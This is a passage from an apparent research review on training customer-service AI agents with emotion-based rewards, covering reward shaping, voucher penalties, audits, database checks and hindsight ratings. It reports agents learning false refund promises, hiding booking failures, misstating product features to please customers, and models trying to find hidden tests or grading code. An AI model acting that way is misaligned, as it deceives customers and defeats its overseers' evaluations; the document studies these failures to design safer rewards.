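To test other explanations, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so the training process alone doesn't explain the damage. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. General knowledge and mathematics scores stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.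 A company that tested only general ability could therefore miss the problem.

Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. But when users stated mistaken beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about rewarding agents for customer emotion. An agent that answers from a customer's records relies less on its memory than a model answering trivia, and an agent trained by reinforcement could also earn reward for correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy.

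### Learning from what users do next

Most users never click a rating button, but almost all react in other ways, such as copying the answer, rephrasing the question, complaining or moving on. In 2026 several teams developed ways to learn from these reactions, with more encouraging results than the experiments on deception and warmth.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use clicks, copies and skips to build a reward model, which is software that predicts how good a reply is and supplies the reward in training. They identify two difficulties. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it, so the absence of a reaction isn't evidence of a bad answer. Some answers also attract more reactions than others, whatever their quality. A simple formula illustrates the second difficulty:

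share who copy = share who are pleased × share of pleased users who copy

Suppose a one-line answer pleases 90% of users and 10% of those copy it, while a draft letter pleases 60% and half of those copy it. Users then copy the answer 9% of the time and the letter 30% of the time, so counting copies would favour the letter. Dividing each reply's copy rate by the share of pleased users who copy it recovers the true figures of 90% and 60%. Wang and colleagues' method sorts the data into four hidden groups and estimates both how often a reply pleases users and how often pleased users copy it. They report that the method produces accurate reward models from several language models, and that models trained with those rewards improve.

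The same correction might help with emotion scores. If a friendly closing question prompts extra thank-yous, a reward model could learn to give them less weight. This would require good data on when customers express pleasure without feeling it, which a company rarely has.

A user's next message can be more informative than a click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on follow-up messages from real conversations. The model re-evaluates its reply with the follow-up included in its input, and training moves it towards what it would have written if it had been given the follow-up in advance. If someone asks for a short, friendly email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second message is unrelated to the first reply, and the method produces almost no training signal. This is useful because a sentiment score would still assign a number to the second message.

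These methods assume that users intervene to get a better answer. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to a user's preferences without retraining it, states this assumption and lists exceptions. The model may misunderstand the complaint, the user may be moving to the next step of the task, or the user's goal may have changed. *UPSHIFT* also defines its target as the user's subjective satisfaction, so even a perfect inference wouldn't show whether a booking exists.

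Complaints can still improve answers when users can see what is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with errors they planted. The larger model corrected 95.6% of these errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one corrected 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. This is stronger evidence than their results from real chatbot conversations, because their automated check agreed much better with human judgement on the planted errors (0.81, where 1 is perfect). But the feedback was simulated, and the models revised individual answers rather than learning permanently from the feedback.

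Learning permanently from complaints requires deciding which ones apply to other people. A language model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in the real conversations as feedback that should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal preference, and training on that message could make the model give vegan recipes to everyone. A service agent could make the same mistake if it learned from one customer's demand for a refund that company rules don't allow.

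Follow-up messages might also expose a false confirmation, but only if training includes those sent after the user discovers the problem. The couple's immediate reply would probably be a thank-you, which gives the agent no reason to change. Their next message might come a week later, from outside the restaurant. If the company treated that message as a new conversation, the lie would keep its good rating. Linking the two conversations would let training correct it.

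## Can an emotion reward be made safe?

Developers can try to keep an agent trained on an emotion reward from learning to placate customers. Some safeguards change the reward itself, for example by penalizing vouchers or by ignoring the customer's mood until the problem is solved. Others keep the reward as it is but limit how far training can change the agent, or check the trained agent against outcomes not used in training. Few researchers have tested these safeguards on agents trained on customer emotion, so part of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as mathematics.

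### A ceiling on vouchers

Compensation is one of the easier shortcuts to control because a company records every voucher it issues. Gao and colleagues at Meituan designed a training method, InteractCS-RL, that controls it. Their agent handles complaints about late, damaged or missing food. Besides talking, it can only give the customer one voucher per conversation, not a refund or another meal.

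Each simulated customer has one of 43 personalities and one of four demands. Some insist on a full refund, some would prefer a refund but will negotiate, some accept any compensation, and some only want the company to acknowledge the problem. The customer's final rating, based on resolution and mood, is one part of the reward. Another part comes from a language model that scores each reply for conduct, including whether the agent gathered enough information before offering a voucher. Before normalisation, the signal for a turn is:

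signal = satisfaction + conduct − λ · voucher

The last term is λ if the agent issues a voucher at that turn and 0 otherwise, so λ acts as the price of a voucher. Training adjusts this price to keep vouchers to 30% of conversations. If eₖ is the voucher rate at training step k minus 30%, the next price is:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + K₁·eₖ + K₂·(e₁ + … + eₖ) + K₃·(eₖ − eₖ₋₁), kept between 0 and 5

The K's are fixed constants. The first adjustment responds to the current excess, the second to an excess that persists, and the third to how quickly the excess is changing. If the agent gives vouchers in 40% of conversations, e is +0.10 and the penalty rises. Once the rate falls below 30%, the penalty can fall again.

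Gao and colleagues compared three versions of their smaller agent, which has 7 billion parameters, on the harder of two sets of simulated customers.

| Penalty for vouchers | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjustable | 30.8% | 2.74 |

A simpler rule for adjusting the penalty for vouchers left the voucher rate at 34.5%. A larger agent with the full method did better, scoring 3.05 for satisfaction and giving vouchers in 27.5% of conversations.

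The agent with the adjustable penalty gave fewer vouchers than the unpenalised one and still had happier customers, which seems odd. The paper doesn't explain this, and chance may be part of the reason. The score of 2.74 had a standard deviation of 0.10 over three tests with 80 customers each. If the other agent's score varied as much, the gap of 0.14 is about 1.7 times its standard error, without accounting for differences between training runs.

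There are also reasons to think the effect could be real. Many of the harder customers insist on a refund and reject vouchers, so a voucher often achieves nothing. Offering one early also uses up the agent's only remedy. A penalty on vouchers gives the agent a reason to find out first what the customer wants. In one of the team's examples, the customer only wants someone to tell the restaurant that the pudding was cold. Large models without this training gave vouchers in 70% to 93% of the harder conversations and scored only 1.73 to 2.18 for satisfaction. The fixed penalty probably also discouraged vouchers that customers would have welcomed.

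The 30% ceiling is less strict than it sounds, since the smaller agent gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations with easier customers. It also limits the number of vouchers, not their value, and doesn't account for who deserves one. If a kitchen ruined half of a day's orders, the ceiling would push the agent to refuse justified claims.

A more basic limitation is that the agent can solve almost nothing. It can't replace the meal or return the money, so the experiment can't show whether limiting vouchers leads an agent to fix more problems. The limit may also make other shortcuts more attractive. In one example, a customer rejects a voucher, refuses to send photographs and demands a refund. The agent eventually replies, "I will initiate the refund process immediately", although it can't issue refunds. The voucher limit doesn't cover such promises. The language model that graded the conversation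 gave it 12 out of 12 for logic, despite instructions to mark down refund promises. In another example, the model that scores individual replies gave a similar promise zero, so automated grading catches only some false promises.

### Emotion as a temporary guide

Another approach is to use emotion to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) provides the mathematics. Lecture slides on the paper (Klassen, 2016) give an example of what can go wrong. In an earlier experiment, a simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A service agent that earned reward whenever a customer's mood improved, but lost none when it worsened, could likewise learn to annoy customers and then soothe them.

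Ng, Harada and Russell's solution gives every situation a score, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it. If the potential is the customer's detected mood m, the extra reward for reply t is:

γmₜ − mₜ₋₁

The discount factor γ has to multiply the new score. Over a conversation of n replies, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

(γm₁ − m₀) + γ(γm₂ − m₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γmₙ − mₙ₋₁) = γⁿmₙ − m₀

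The intermediate scores cancel, as they did for undiscounted changes in mood. If the developer sets the final score mₙ to zero, the extra rewards add up to −m₀ for every policy. The agent can't affect the opening mood m₀, so these rewards can't change how policies rank by total reward.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps in a loop can still earn extra reward, but that no policy can increase its total reward by looping. An agent that annoys a customer and then soothes them regains only the reward it lost by annoying them.

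*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. A detector that scores every "thank you" too highly could therefore slow training, but it couldn't make a placating policy the best one.

The guarantee fails if the final mood still counts, because the agent can influence γⁿmₙ. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. The first earns a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000. With the extra reward, the endings are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. A false promise that delights the customer is like the second ending.

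Leaving out the last change in mood doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still benefit from the mood just before the end. In the earlier refund call, the honest agent's customer went from −0.6 to −0.1 after the third reply and +0.4 after the last, while the dishonest agent's customer went from −0.6 to +0.4 and then +0.3 at the same points. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up as follows.

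| Treatment of the ending | Honest bad news | False assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Final mood counts | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Last change left out | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Final score set to zero | +0.6 | +0.6 |

In the last row, emotion no longer gives either agent an advantage. If a refund that really arrives is worth one point, the honest agent earns 1.6 and the dishonest one 0.6. Grześ requires the final score to be zero wherever training stops a conversation, including when the software cuts it off after a fixed number of turns.

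The missing γ also explains why the false assurance earned more than the honest reply earlier in this example. With plain changes in mood and a discount factor of 0.9, the false assurance earned 0.72 from the second reply onwards, and the honest reply earned 0.64. If each new score is multiplied by 0.9, the false assurance earns 0.62 and the honest reply earns 0.69, even with the final mood included.

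This safeguard doesn't fix flaws in the main reward, so the agent will still learn to make false promises if the company counts them as successes. The guarantee also requires that each reply receive credit for everything that follows, not just for the customer's next reaction. Because the extra rewards add the same amount for every policy, an agent that solves problems rudely earns as much reward as one that solves them kindly. A company that values a pleasant conversation for its own sake would have to reward it separately.

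Ferreira and Lefèvre (2013), in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*, proposed using signals such as facial expressions, posture and gaze as the potential in dialogue systems. Riou, Jabaian and colleagues (2021), in *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser*, tested a similar method with people, although their potential was a score that an expert gave each reply, not a detected emotion. Their system discussed pictures of fruit with users and tried to work out each picture's message. After 140 training conversations, it succeeded in 89% of test conversations, compared with 70% for a version that learned to interpret language but chose its replies using handwritten rules. This shows that the method can work with little data, but not how much the extra rewards helped, because the comparison didn't include the same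 learning system without them.

### Mood counts only after resolution

A company that does want to reward a pleasant conversation can make that reward depend on solving the problem. Let R be 1 if the company has confirmed that the problem is solved and 0 otherwise, let m be the customer's mood on a scale from 0 to 1, and let w be the weight on mood. The two usual choices are:

weighted sum = R + w·m
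conditional reward = R · (1 + w·m)

Suppose w is 2. In one conversation, the agent sends the refund but the customer is still annoyed about the wait. In the other, the agent makes a false promise and the customer is delighted.

| Conversation | Weighted sum | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refund sent, mood 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| False promise, mood 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, a good enough mood makes up for failing to solve the problem. Lowering w to 0.5 prevents this within a single conversation, but mood can still outweigh solutions over many conversations. Suppose one agent solves 60% of problems and leaves customers with an average mood of 0.5, while another solves 50% and leaves them at 0.8. The weighted sum gives the first agent 0.85 and the second 0.90. If mood is the same whether or not the problem was solved, the conditional reward gives them 0.75 and 0.70, so the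 agent that solves more problems scores higher.

The conditional reward limits the trade-off but doesn't remove it. With w at 0.5, a solved problem earns between 1 and 1.5 points. In the extreme case, an agent that solved 41% of problems and left those customers delighted would earn a higher average reward than one that solved 60% and left those customers furious. The mood scale also has to start at zero. If it ran from −1 to +1 and w were above 1, solving a furious customer's problem could earn less than failing to solve it.

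Researchers often combine rewards in a weighted sum. LUSTER, the booking agent, combines its success and emotion rewards this way. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the reward for a chatbot includes the user's sentiment and laughter, each with a weight of 0.10.

The best evidence for the conditional form comes from training models on mathematics problems. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a project at NVIDIA, trained models to answer correctly and keep their answers short. Shortness is much easier to learn than correctness, as soothing is in the effort model. In one small model, the score for length was almost perfect within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. In a larger model, reducing the weight on length to three-quarters or half its original value had little effect on how often answers were too long.

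Liu and colleagues then rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. With their own training method, accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A similar condition on an emotion reward might lead to more solved problems but also a few more irritated customers.

The gain depended partly on the training method. With ordinary group relative policy optimization, the conditional reward improved accuracy on that competition but reduced it on three of the other four tests. The ordinary method adds the rewards together before comparing attempts, which can discard information. If one of two attempts earns neither of two rewards, the other is reinforced equally whether it earned one reward or both. A service agent that solved the problem and pleased the customer might therefore learn no more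 than if it had only pleased the customer. Liu and colleagues' method compares the attempts on each reward separately before adding the results, so an attempt that earns both rewards is reinforced twice as strongly as one that earns a single reward.

Software could check the mathematical answers in these experiments immediately, which is often impossible in customer service. A refund may take days to arrive, so the company has to delay the reward or rely on an early sign of success. If that sign is the agent's own statement that it has sent the money, a false statement earns the agent the reward for mood as well as the reward for success. The company would also need a separate rule for rewarding correct refusals, since they don't count as solved problems.

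A conditional reward also provides no feedback when every attempt in a group fails, which is common with hard problems. This slows training, but it also means the agent isn't rewarded for placating customers whose problems it can't yet solve.

### Emotion as information

The agent can also receive the emotion score as an input while its reward depends only on whether it resolves the customer's problem. This keeps much of the score's usefulness. When the score suggests that a customer is upset, the agent can still ask a simpler question, explain a delay or transfer the call to a person.

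Such an agent can still learn to soothe customers when soothing helps. If one calming step gets an upset customer to explain the problem properly, as in the effort model, training on resolution alone would favour taking that step and spending the remaining steps on solving the problem. The agent can also learn to ignore the emotion score if it is misleading.

Researchers have tried this in several ways. Shi and Yu gave their bus information agent the caller's sentiment as an input when it learned from recorded examples. Feng and colleagues describe work from 2010 that included the user's emotion in the agent's representation of the conversation and calculated the best policy directly, which isn't feasible for larger problems. Their own trial with people also suggested that an agent can benefit from recognising emotions and adjusting its tone, even without an emotion reward.

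Developers mainly lose the mid-conversation feedback that attracted them to emotion scores. The agent also gets no reward for being pleasant when that doesn't help it solve the problem.

Giving the agent the customer's detected mood can cause harm even if emotion is removed from the reward. If the company measures resolution by whether the customer complains again, the agent could use the mood to identify customers who are likely to give up, and then help them less, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots targeted susceptible users. Detector errors would also still affect how the agent treats people, though they would no longer directly affect its reward.

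### Staying close to the starting agent

Training can also include a penalty for drifting from the agent that the company started with. A common version subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones:

objective = average reward − β · average of log[π(a | h) ÷ π₀(a | h)]

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice between replies, the policy that maximises this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to:

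π₀(a | h) · exp(reward for a ÷ β)

Suppose the starting agent gives a false assurance in 1% of difficult calls and an honest answer in the rest, and the false assurance earns 0.5 more reward. The best policy under the penalty gives the false assurance in about 2.7% of those calls when β is 0.5, and in 60% when β is 0.1. The penalty can therefore keep false assurances rare, but only if it is strong enough relative to the extra reward they earn.

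The penalty would hold back a useful new habit just as much. If the starting agent looked for a stuck payment in only 1% of calls, and this earned the same extra 0.5, the rate would also rise to 2.7% or 60%. The penalty also preserves the starting agent's faults. Before training, Meituan's smaller model gave vouchers in 77.5% of the harder conversations, so a strong penalty for drift would have worked against the voucher ceiling.

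Gao and colleagues used such a penalty with β set to 0.005. The right strength depends on the scale of the rewards, so this value doesn't carry over to other systems. They also didn't report results without the penalty, so their results don't show how much it helped.

Stopping training early is a cruder way to limit drift. It works only if the agent learns useful behaviour before it learns to exploit the reward, and it can learn to exploit the reward first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the small model, correctness fell during the first 100 steps while the score for length, which was easier to earn, rose quickly. With the ordinary training method, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, but the length score stayed nearly perfect and so gave no sign of when to stop. Similarly, a developer who tracks only customers' mood could stop after the agent has learned to apologise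 but before it has learned to find the missing payment. To decide when to stop, the developer needs a separate measure of whether the agent solves problems.

### Audits against outcomes left out of training

An audit tests the trained agent on something its reward did not include. Gao and colleagues did a limited version of this with τ²-bench, a set of simulated tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. In the shop and airline tasks, software checks whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information and whether the database ends up correct, for example with the right items marked for return. The agent had not trained on either kind of business.

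| Share of tasks completed by the larger model | Shop | Airline | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.7% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| After imitation | 43.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| After InteractCS-RL | 47.4% | 28.0% | 24.6% |

This is encouraging because an agent can't pass by pleasing the customer. But the reward combined satisfaction, conduct and the cost of vouchers, so the improvement doesn't show that the emotional part helped. And because the audit took place in businesses other than food delivery, it doesn't show whether the food delivery agent had learned to make more promises it couldn't keep.

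One task shows why checking the database matters. A simulated customer wants to return a vacuum cleaner, headphones and a smart watch. The agent trained by imitation finds the right order but doesn't recognise the vacuum cleaner as the "cleaner" it is looking for. The customer gives up on that item and agrees to return the other two. The conversation ends without an argument, but the software marks the task as failed because one return is missing.

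An audit of a live agent can miss false promises if the sample is too small or includes too few vulnerable customers. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no false promises, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 10,000 false promises in a million conversations. A random sample also contains few of the customers an agent is most likely to exploit. If 2% of customers rarely check whether a credit has arrived, only about six of the 300 conversations would involve them. To test whether the agent targets these customers, the company would need a separate sample of them, which requires knowing who they are.

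Some failures are rare enough that auditors should create them deliberately. They could connect the agent to a copy of the booking system in which some bookings fail, then compare what the agent tells the customer with the system's error messages. This would have exposed the booking agent that learned to hide failures.

An audit loses some of its value each time the company uses it to choose between agents. If developers train 20 versions and keep the one with the best audit result, they are optimising for the audit as well, though more weakly than with a reward. That version may have scored best through luck or by exploiting a weakness in the audit. A second audit that played no part in the choice would help show whether the improvement is real.

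## What could be rewarded instead of emotion?

A company can base its agent's reward on company records, the number of customers who come back, ratings requested once the outcome is known, or expert reviews of conversations, rather than on the customer's mood. These measures differ in how closely they follow resolution, how late they arrive, what they cost, and how an agent could score well on them without solving anything.

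### Checking the database

The quickest alternative is to check what the agent did, as in the τ²-bench audit of the Meituan agent. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), at Sierra, built the original version, τ-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records in a copy of the company's database. The designers decide in advance what the database should contain when the conversation ends. Software then computes:

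reward = D · F

D is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and F is 1 if the agent's replies contain the facts the customer needed. Otherwise each is 0. If a customer is due refunds for a lamp and a kettle, an agent gets no reward for returning only the lamp, or for returning both and adding an unauthorised voucher. If company rules forbid a refund, the correct database is unchanged, so an agent can get the full reward for a refusal that annoys the customer.

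The check can detect failures that neither the customer nor a reader of the transcript would notice. In an example from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an agent correctly told a customer that a purchase had earned 155 loyalty points, but it had run the checkout twice, so the account contained 310. A language model judging the replies accepted them. Microsoft describes an agent that confirmed a guest's special request but left that field of the booking empty, which the guest would discover only at check-in.

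Automatic checks also work as a training signal. Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen* reports training a mid-sized Alibaba model on 1,540 simulated business tasks. The model's success rate on the shop tasks in the latest version of τ-bench rose by 8.9 points to 86.8%. The share of test tasks in which it consulted the company's documents before changing any data also rose, from 49.6% to 81.5%. Toloka sells training tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in the result.

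The best agents complete almost all the tasks in some versions of the test. The top score on the telephone company tasks is 99.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. In March 2026 Sierra released a harder version, in which the agent works for a bank and has to find the rules in 698 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the paper that introduced it, still rewards the agent for reaching the correct final database. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks at launch, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Qwen3.8 Max currently leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. Part of the latest increase may come from better grading, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched in August to a version that fixed errors in how agents were graded after they recovered from a setback.

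Sierra also reports how often an agent completes the same task several times in a row. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all four attempts on 20.6% of the bank tasks. If every task had been equally hard, with a 37.4% chance of success each time, the figure would have been 2.0%. So the model handles some tasks reliably and fails others almost every time. Knowing this helps a company decide which requests to give it.

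### Faults in the answer key

A database check is reliable only if its designers specified the correct result. The Princeton leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or description. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that in some of them the expected answer contradicts the company rules, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the rules forbid it. An agent trained on such a task would learn to break the rules, even though the reward doesn't depend on emotion.

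Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 112 conversations from the shop tasks in τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with 11 of the automatic verdicts. Eight of these failed an agent that had succeeded, and three passed an agent that had failed. In one example, a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. (The audit files this under shop tasks although it is about flights, so its own labelling isn't perfect either.)

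The three wrong passes are more worrying for training. In one, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without returning anything. The agent still passed because the database was unchanged and the task didn't explicitly require the returns. An agent that learned from this would transfer customers more often. When an agent is right to refuse a request, the database also stays unchanged, so designers have to make sure that an agent can't pass these tasks by doing nothing.

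Agents may also try to cheat the check itself. In Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, AI models build service agents, and Sierra tests those agents on tasks the models haven't seen. In 17% to 42% of runs, the model tried at least once to cheat, for example by looking for the hidden tests or the grading mechanism. No attempt succeeded, but a company that trains on a database check would have to block the agent's access to the software that computes the reward.

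### What a correct database leaves out

Yao and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for good service. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which also uses final-state checks, notes that such checks don't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. An agent that is rude and repeatedly asks for the same order number can still get a full score if it issues the right refund.

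A company can still give the agent information about emotion. When simulated bank customers grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the documents again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models kept to their original plan. The database check didn't reward it for cheering the customer up, but noticing the frustration could help it reach the correct result.

The biggest difficulty is that live calls have no known correct result to check against. Designers can specify one for a simulated customer because they know what the customer wants and what the records contain. For a real complaint, someone would have to work out the correct result separately, which is most of the work of handling the complaint. Companies can more easily check individual statements. If the agent tells a customer that it has sent $80, software can look for an $80 payment. This check would expose the false confirmations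 that Williams and colleagues' booking agent learned to give, but it can't show whether $80 was the right amount.

### Counting customers who come back

Repeat contact is the share of customers who contact the company again about the same problem within a set period. First-contact resolution is the share of problems that the company solves the first time the customer gets in touch. Companies often can't observe directly whether a problem was solved, so they commonly treat a first contact as successful if the customer doesn't return.

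The measure is cheap, and it reflects what happened after the conversation. But it counts only the unsolved problems that customers bring back. If customers with solved problems stay away, then:

repeat contact = share of problems unsolved × share of those customers who return

Suppose an agent solves 700 of 1,000 problems and 60% of the other 300 customers come back, so repeat contact is 18%. A second agent solves 650 but tells customers that the decision is final, or that asking again will delay their case. If only 20% of the 350 customers with unsolved problems return, repeat contact falls to 7%. The company would report first-contact resolution of 93% for the second agent and 82% for the first, although the second solved fewer problems.

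The length of the period matters as well. T-Tech's 48-hour limit would miss a false promise that a refund will arrive in five days, because the customer has no reason to return before then. A 30-day limit would include most complaints about such promises but delay the reward by a month. The company must also recognise when a phone call on Tuesday and a chat on Friday concern the same problem.

An agent can be rewarded for discouraging customers because nobody checks with those who stay silent. A company could contact a random sample of them after a few weeks and ask whether their problem is solved. With 300 answers, it could estimate the share of unsolved problems to within about six percentage points. This would cost far less than contacting everyone. However, customers who had given up might be the least likely to reply.

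### Payment for each resolution

Some companies already pay for service agents based on resolutions. Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. Under Fin's terms, a resolution is confirmed if the customer indicates that the last answer was satisfactory, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A conversation can therefore count as resolved even if the customer gave up.

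Intercom's terms offer some protection by cancelling the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. Older terms gave customers 24 hours to return and indicate whether the answer had helped. The current terms cover only a return to the same conversation, so the original charge may stand if the customer telephones or starts a new chat.

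In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's user forum, an Intercom customer called bosbeest objects to the assumption behind these charges. bosbeest argues that if staff have to write to someone after Fin's answer, the problem probably wasn't solved. Intercom replied that it had described the rule wrongly at an event. A later message from staff doesn't cancel the charge if the person Fin answered didn't ask for further help.

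Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers confirm that Fin helped, 400 leave in silence, and half of those 400 still have their problem. Because silence counts as a resolution, the company pays $693, including $198 for unsolved problems. That may still be cheaper than paying staff to answer, and the company can allow for the unsolved problems when it compares prices.

Using the same rule as a training reward would be riskier. An agent rewarded for silence would get the same reward for exhausting customers as for helping them, and it could learn how to exhaust them over thousands of conversations. It is unclear from Intercom's published accounts whether assumed resolutions count in Fin's training. Under Fin's terms, companies also pay for some conversations that end with a transfer to staff, provided that the agent has completed the procedure they designed. This is reasonable for billing, since collecting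 the details of a case is useful work, but the customer's problem may be no closer to a solution.

### Ratings after the outcome

A customer who has been promised a refund can better rate the service after the promised date. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) tested how much this timing matters. (This is a different Liang from the one behind the turn-by-turn satisfaction estimator.) Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows people a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

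In the main experiment, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop. Each customer chooses between three products and has one absolute requirement, such as a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, but the customer can find out about them only by asking. The researchers measured how well the purchase served the customer with this formula:

U = 0, if the customer buys nothing
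U = −1, if the product lacks the required feature
U = lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid, if the product has the feature

Suppose dishwashers at $770 and $950 both have adjustable racks. Buying the first gives a utility of 1, and buying the second gives 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81. Buying a dishwasher without adjustable racks gives −1 at any price.

In each of 10,000 training examples, a customer simulated by a large Meta model talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the one with the better service. The customer made this choice before learning whether the purchased product met the requirement in the ordinary version, and after learning this in the hindsight version.

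With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. On a scale from −1 to +1, one small chatbot finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and its customers would have done better to buy nothing, for a utility of 0. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose, and the chatbot finished with a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Similar experiments with restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

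The improvement came with much lower satisfaction among customers of the more honest chatbot. A utility of 0.18 is also only a little better than buying nothing, though customers can't reach the maximum of 1 when no product meets the requirement.

### Why hindsight helps

Let s stand for the facts that decide whether a purchase is good, such as whether the dishwasher has adjustable racks. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback reflect:

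immediate feedback = Σₛ b(s) · U(s)
hindsight feedback = Σₛ P(s) · U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the customer gives to each possibility after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is the probability in a simulation that doesn't use the conversation. Suppose a $584 dishwasher has a 50% chance of having adjustable racks, and would be the cheapest suitable one if it did. Its expected utility is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 95%, immediate feedback rises to 0.90, but hindsight feedback stays at 0. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it isn't rewarded for making the product sound better than it is.

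The simulation doesn't need to be accurate for this to work, because the chatbot's words can't change the simulation's errors. In the detector equation given earlier, these errors belong to ε rather than b(a). Liang and colleagues tested this by simulating the outcomes with the small chatbot's own model instead of the large one, and utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Hindsight also has to reach far enough into the future. If the customer sees N steps after the conversation, the hindsight estimate of the difference between two chatbots can be wrong by at most:

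γᴺ⁺¹ · (largest reward − smallest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.38 after 30. The limit falls smoothly, but information often arrives all at once, as when a customer waiting for a refund learns little on the fourth day and almost everything on the fifth.

### People who learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and split them equally between a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and one trained with hindsight. Each person had a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

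| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have found no difference between the chatbots. That rating correlated with utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot but had no significant correlation with it among users of the other, as one would expect if training had taught that chatbot to please people regardless of what they bought.

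This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter more than the rating itself, but the participants were choosing imaginary products from ten scenarios with prepared replies. They also learned the outcome within minutes. Real customers would have to answer another survey weeks later, and many don't answer the first one.

Hindsight can also miss harm that the customer never discovers. In one example, dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had adjustable racks, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. Similarly, a service agent could pay half of the refund a customer was owed. A customer who didn't know the correct amount might still give an excellent rating after the money arrived.

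### Customer effort

Companies can ask customers how easy it was to get help, or estimate their effort from the number of messages, transfers and repeated requests for information. The estimate is available immediately and costs almost nothing. It is also somewhat related to satisfaction, since Gooding and Grefenstette found that longer troubleshooting conversations received lower ratings.

Customer effort is less closely connected with resolution. The easiest conversation for a customer may be one in which the agent agrees to everything and does nothing. An agent rewarded for low customer effort could also skip an identity check or the question that would reveal the fault.

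Dividing total effort by the number of solved problems makes this harder. Suppose two agents each serve 1,000 customers. The first spends six minutes with each customer and solves 700 problems, or 8.6 minutes per solution. The second spends four minutes with each and solves 400, or 10 minutes per solution. The first agent now scores better, as it should. But the company has to know which problems were solved to calculate this score, so it can improve a check of resolution but can't replace one.

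### Expert review

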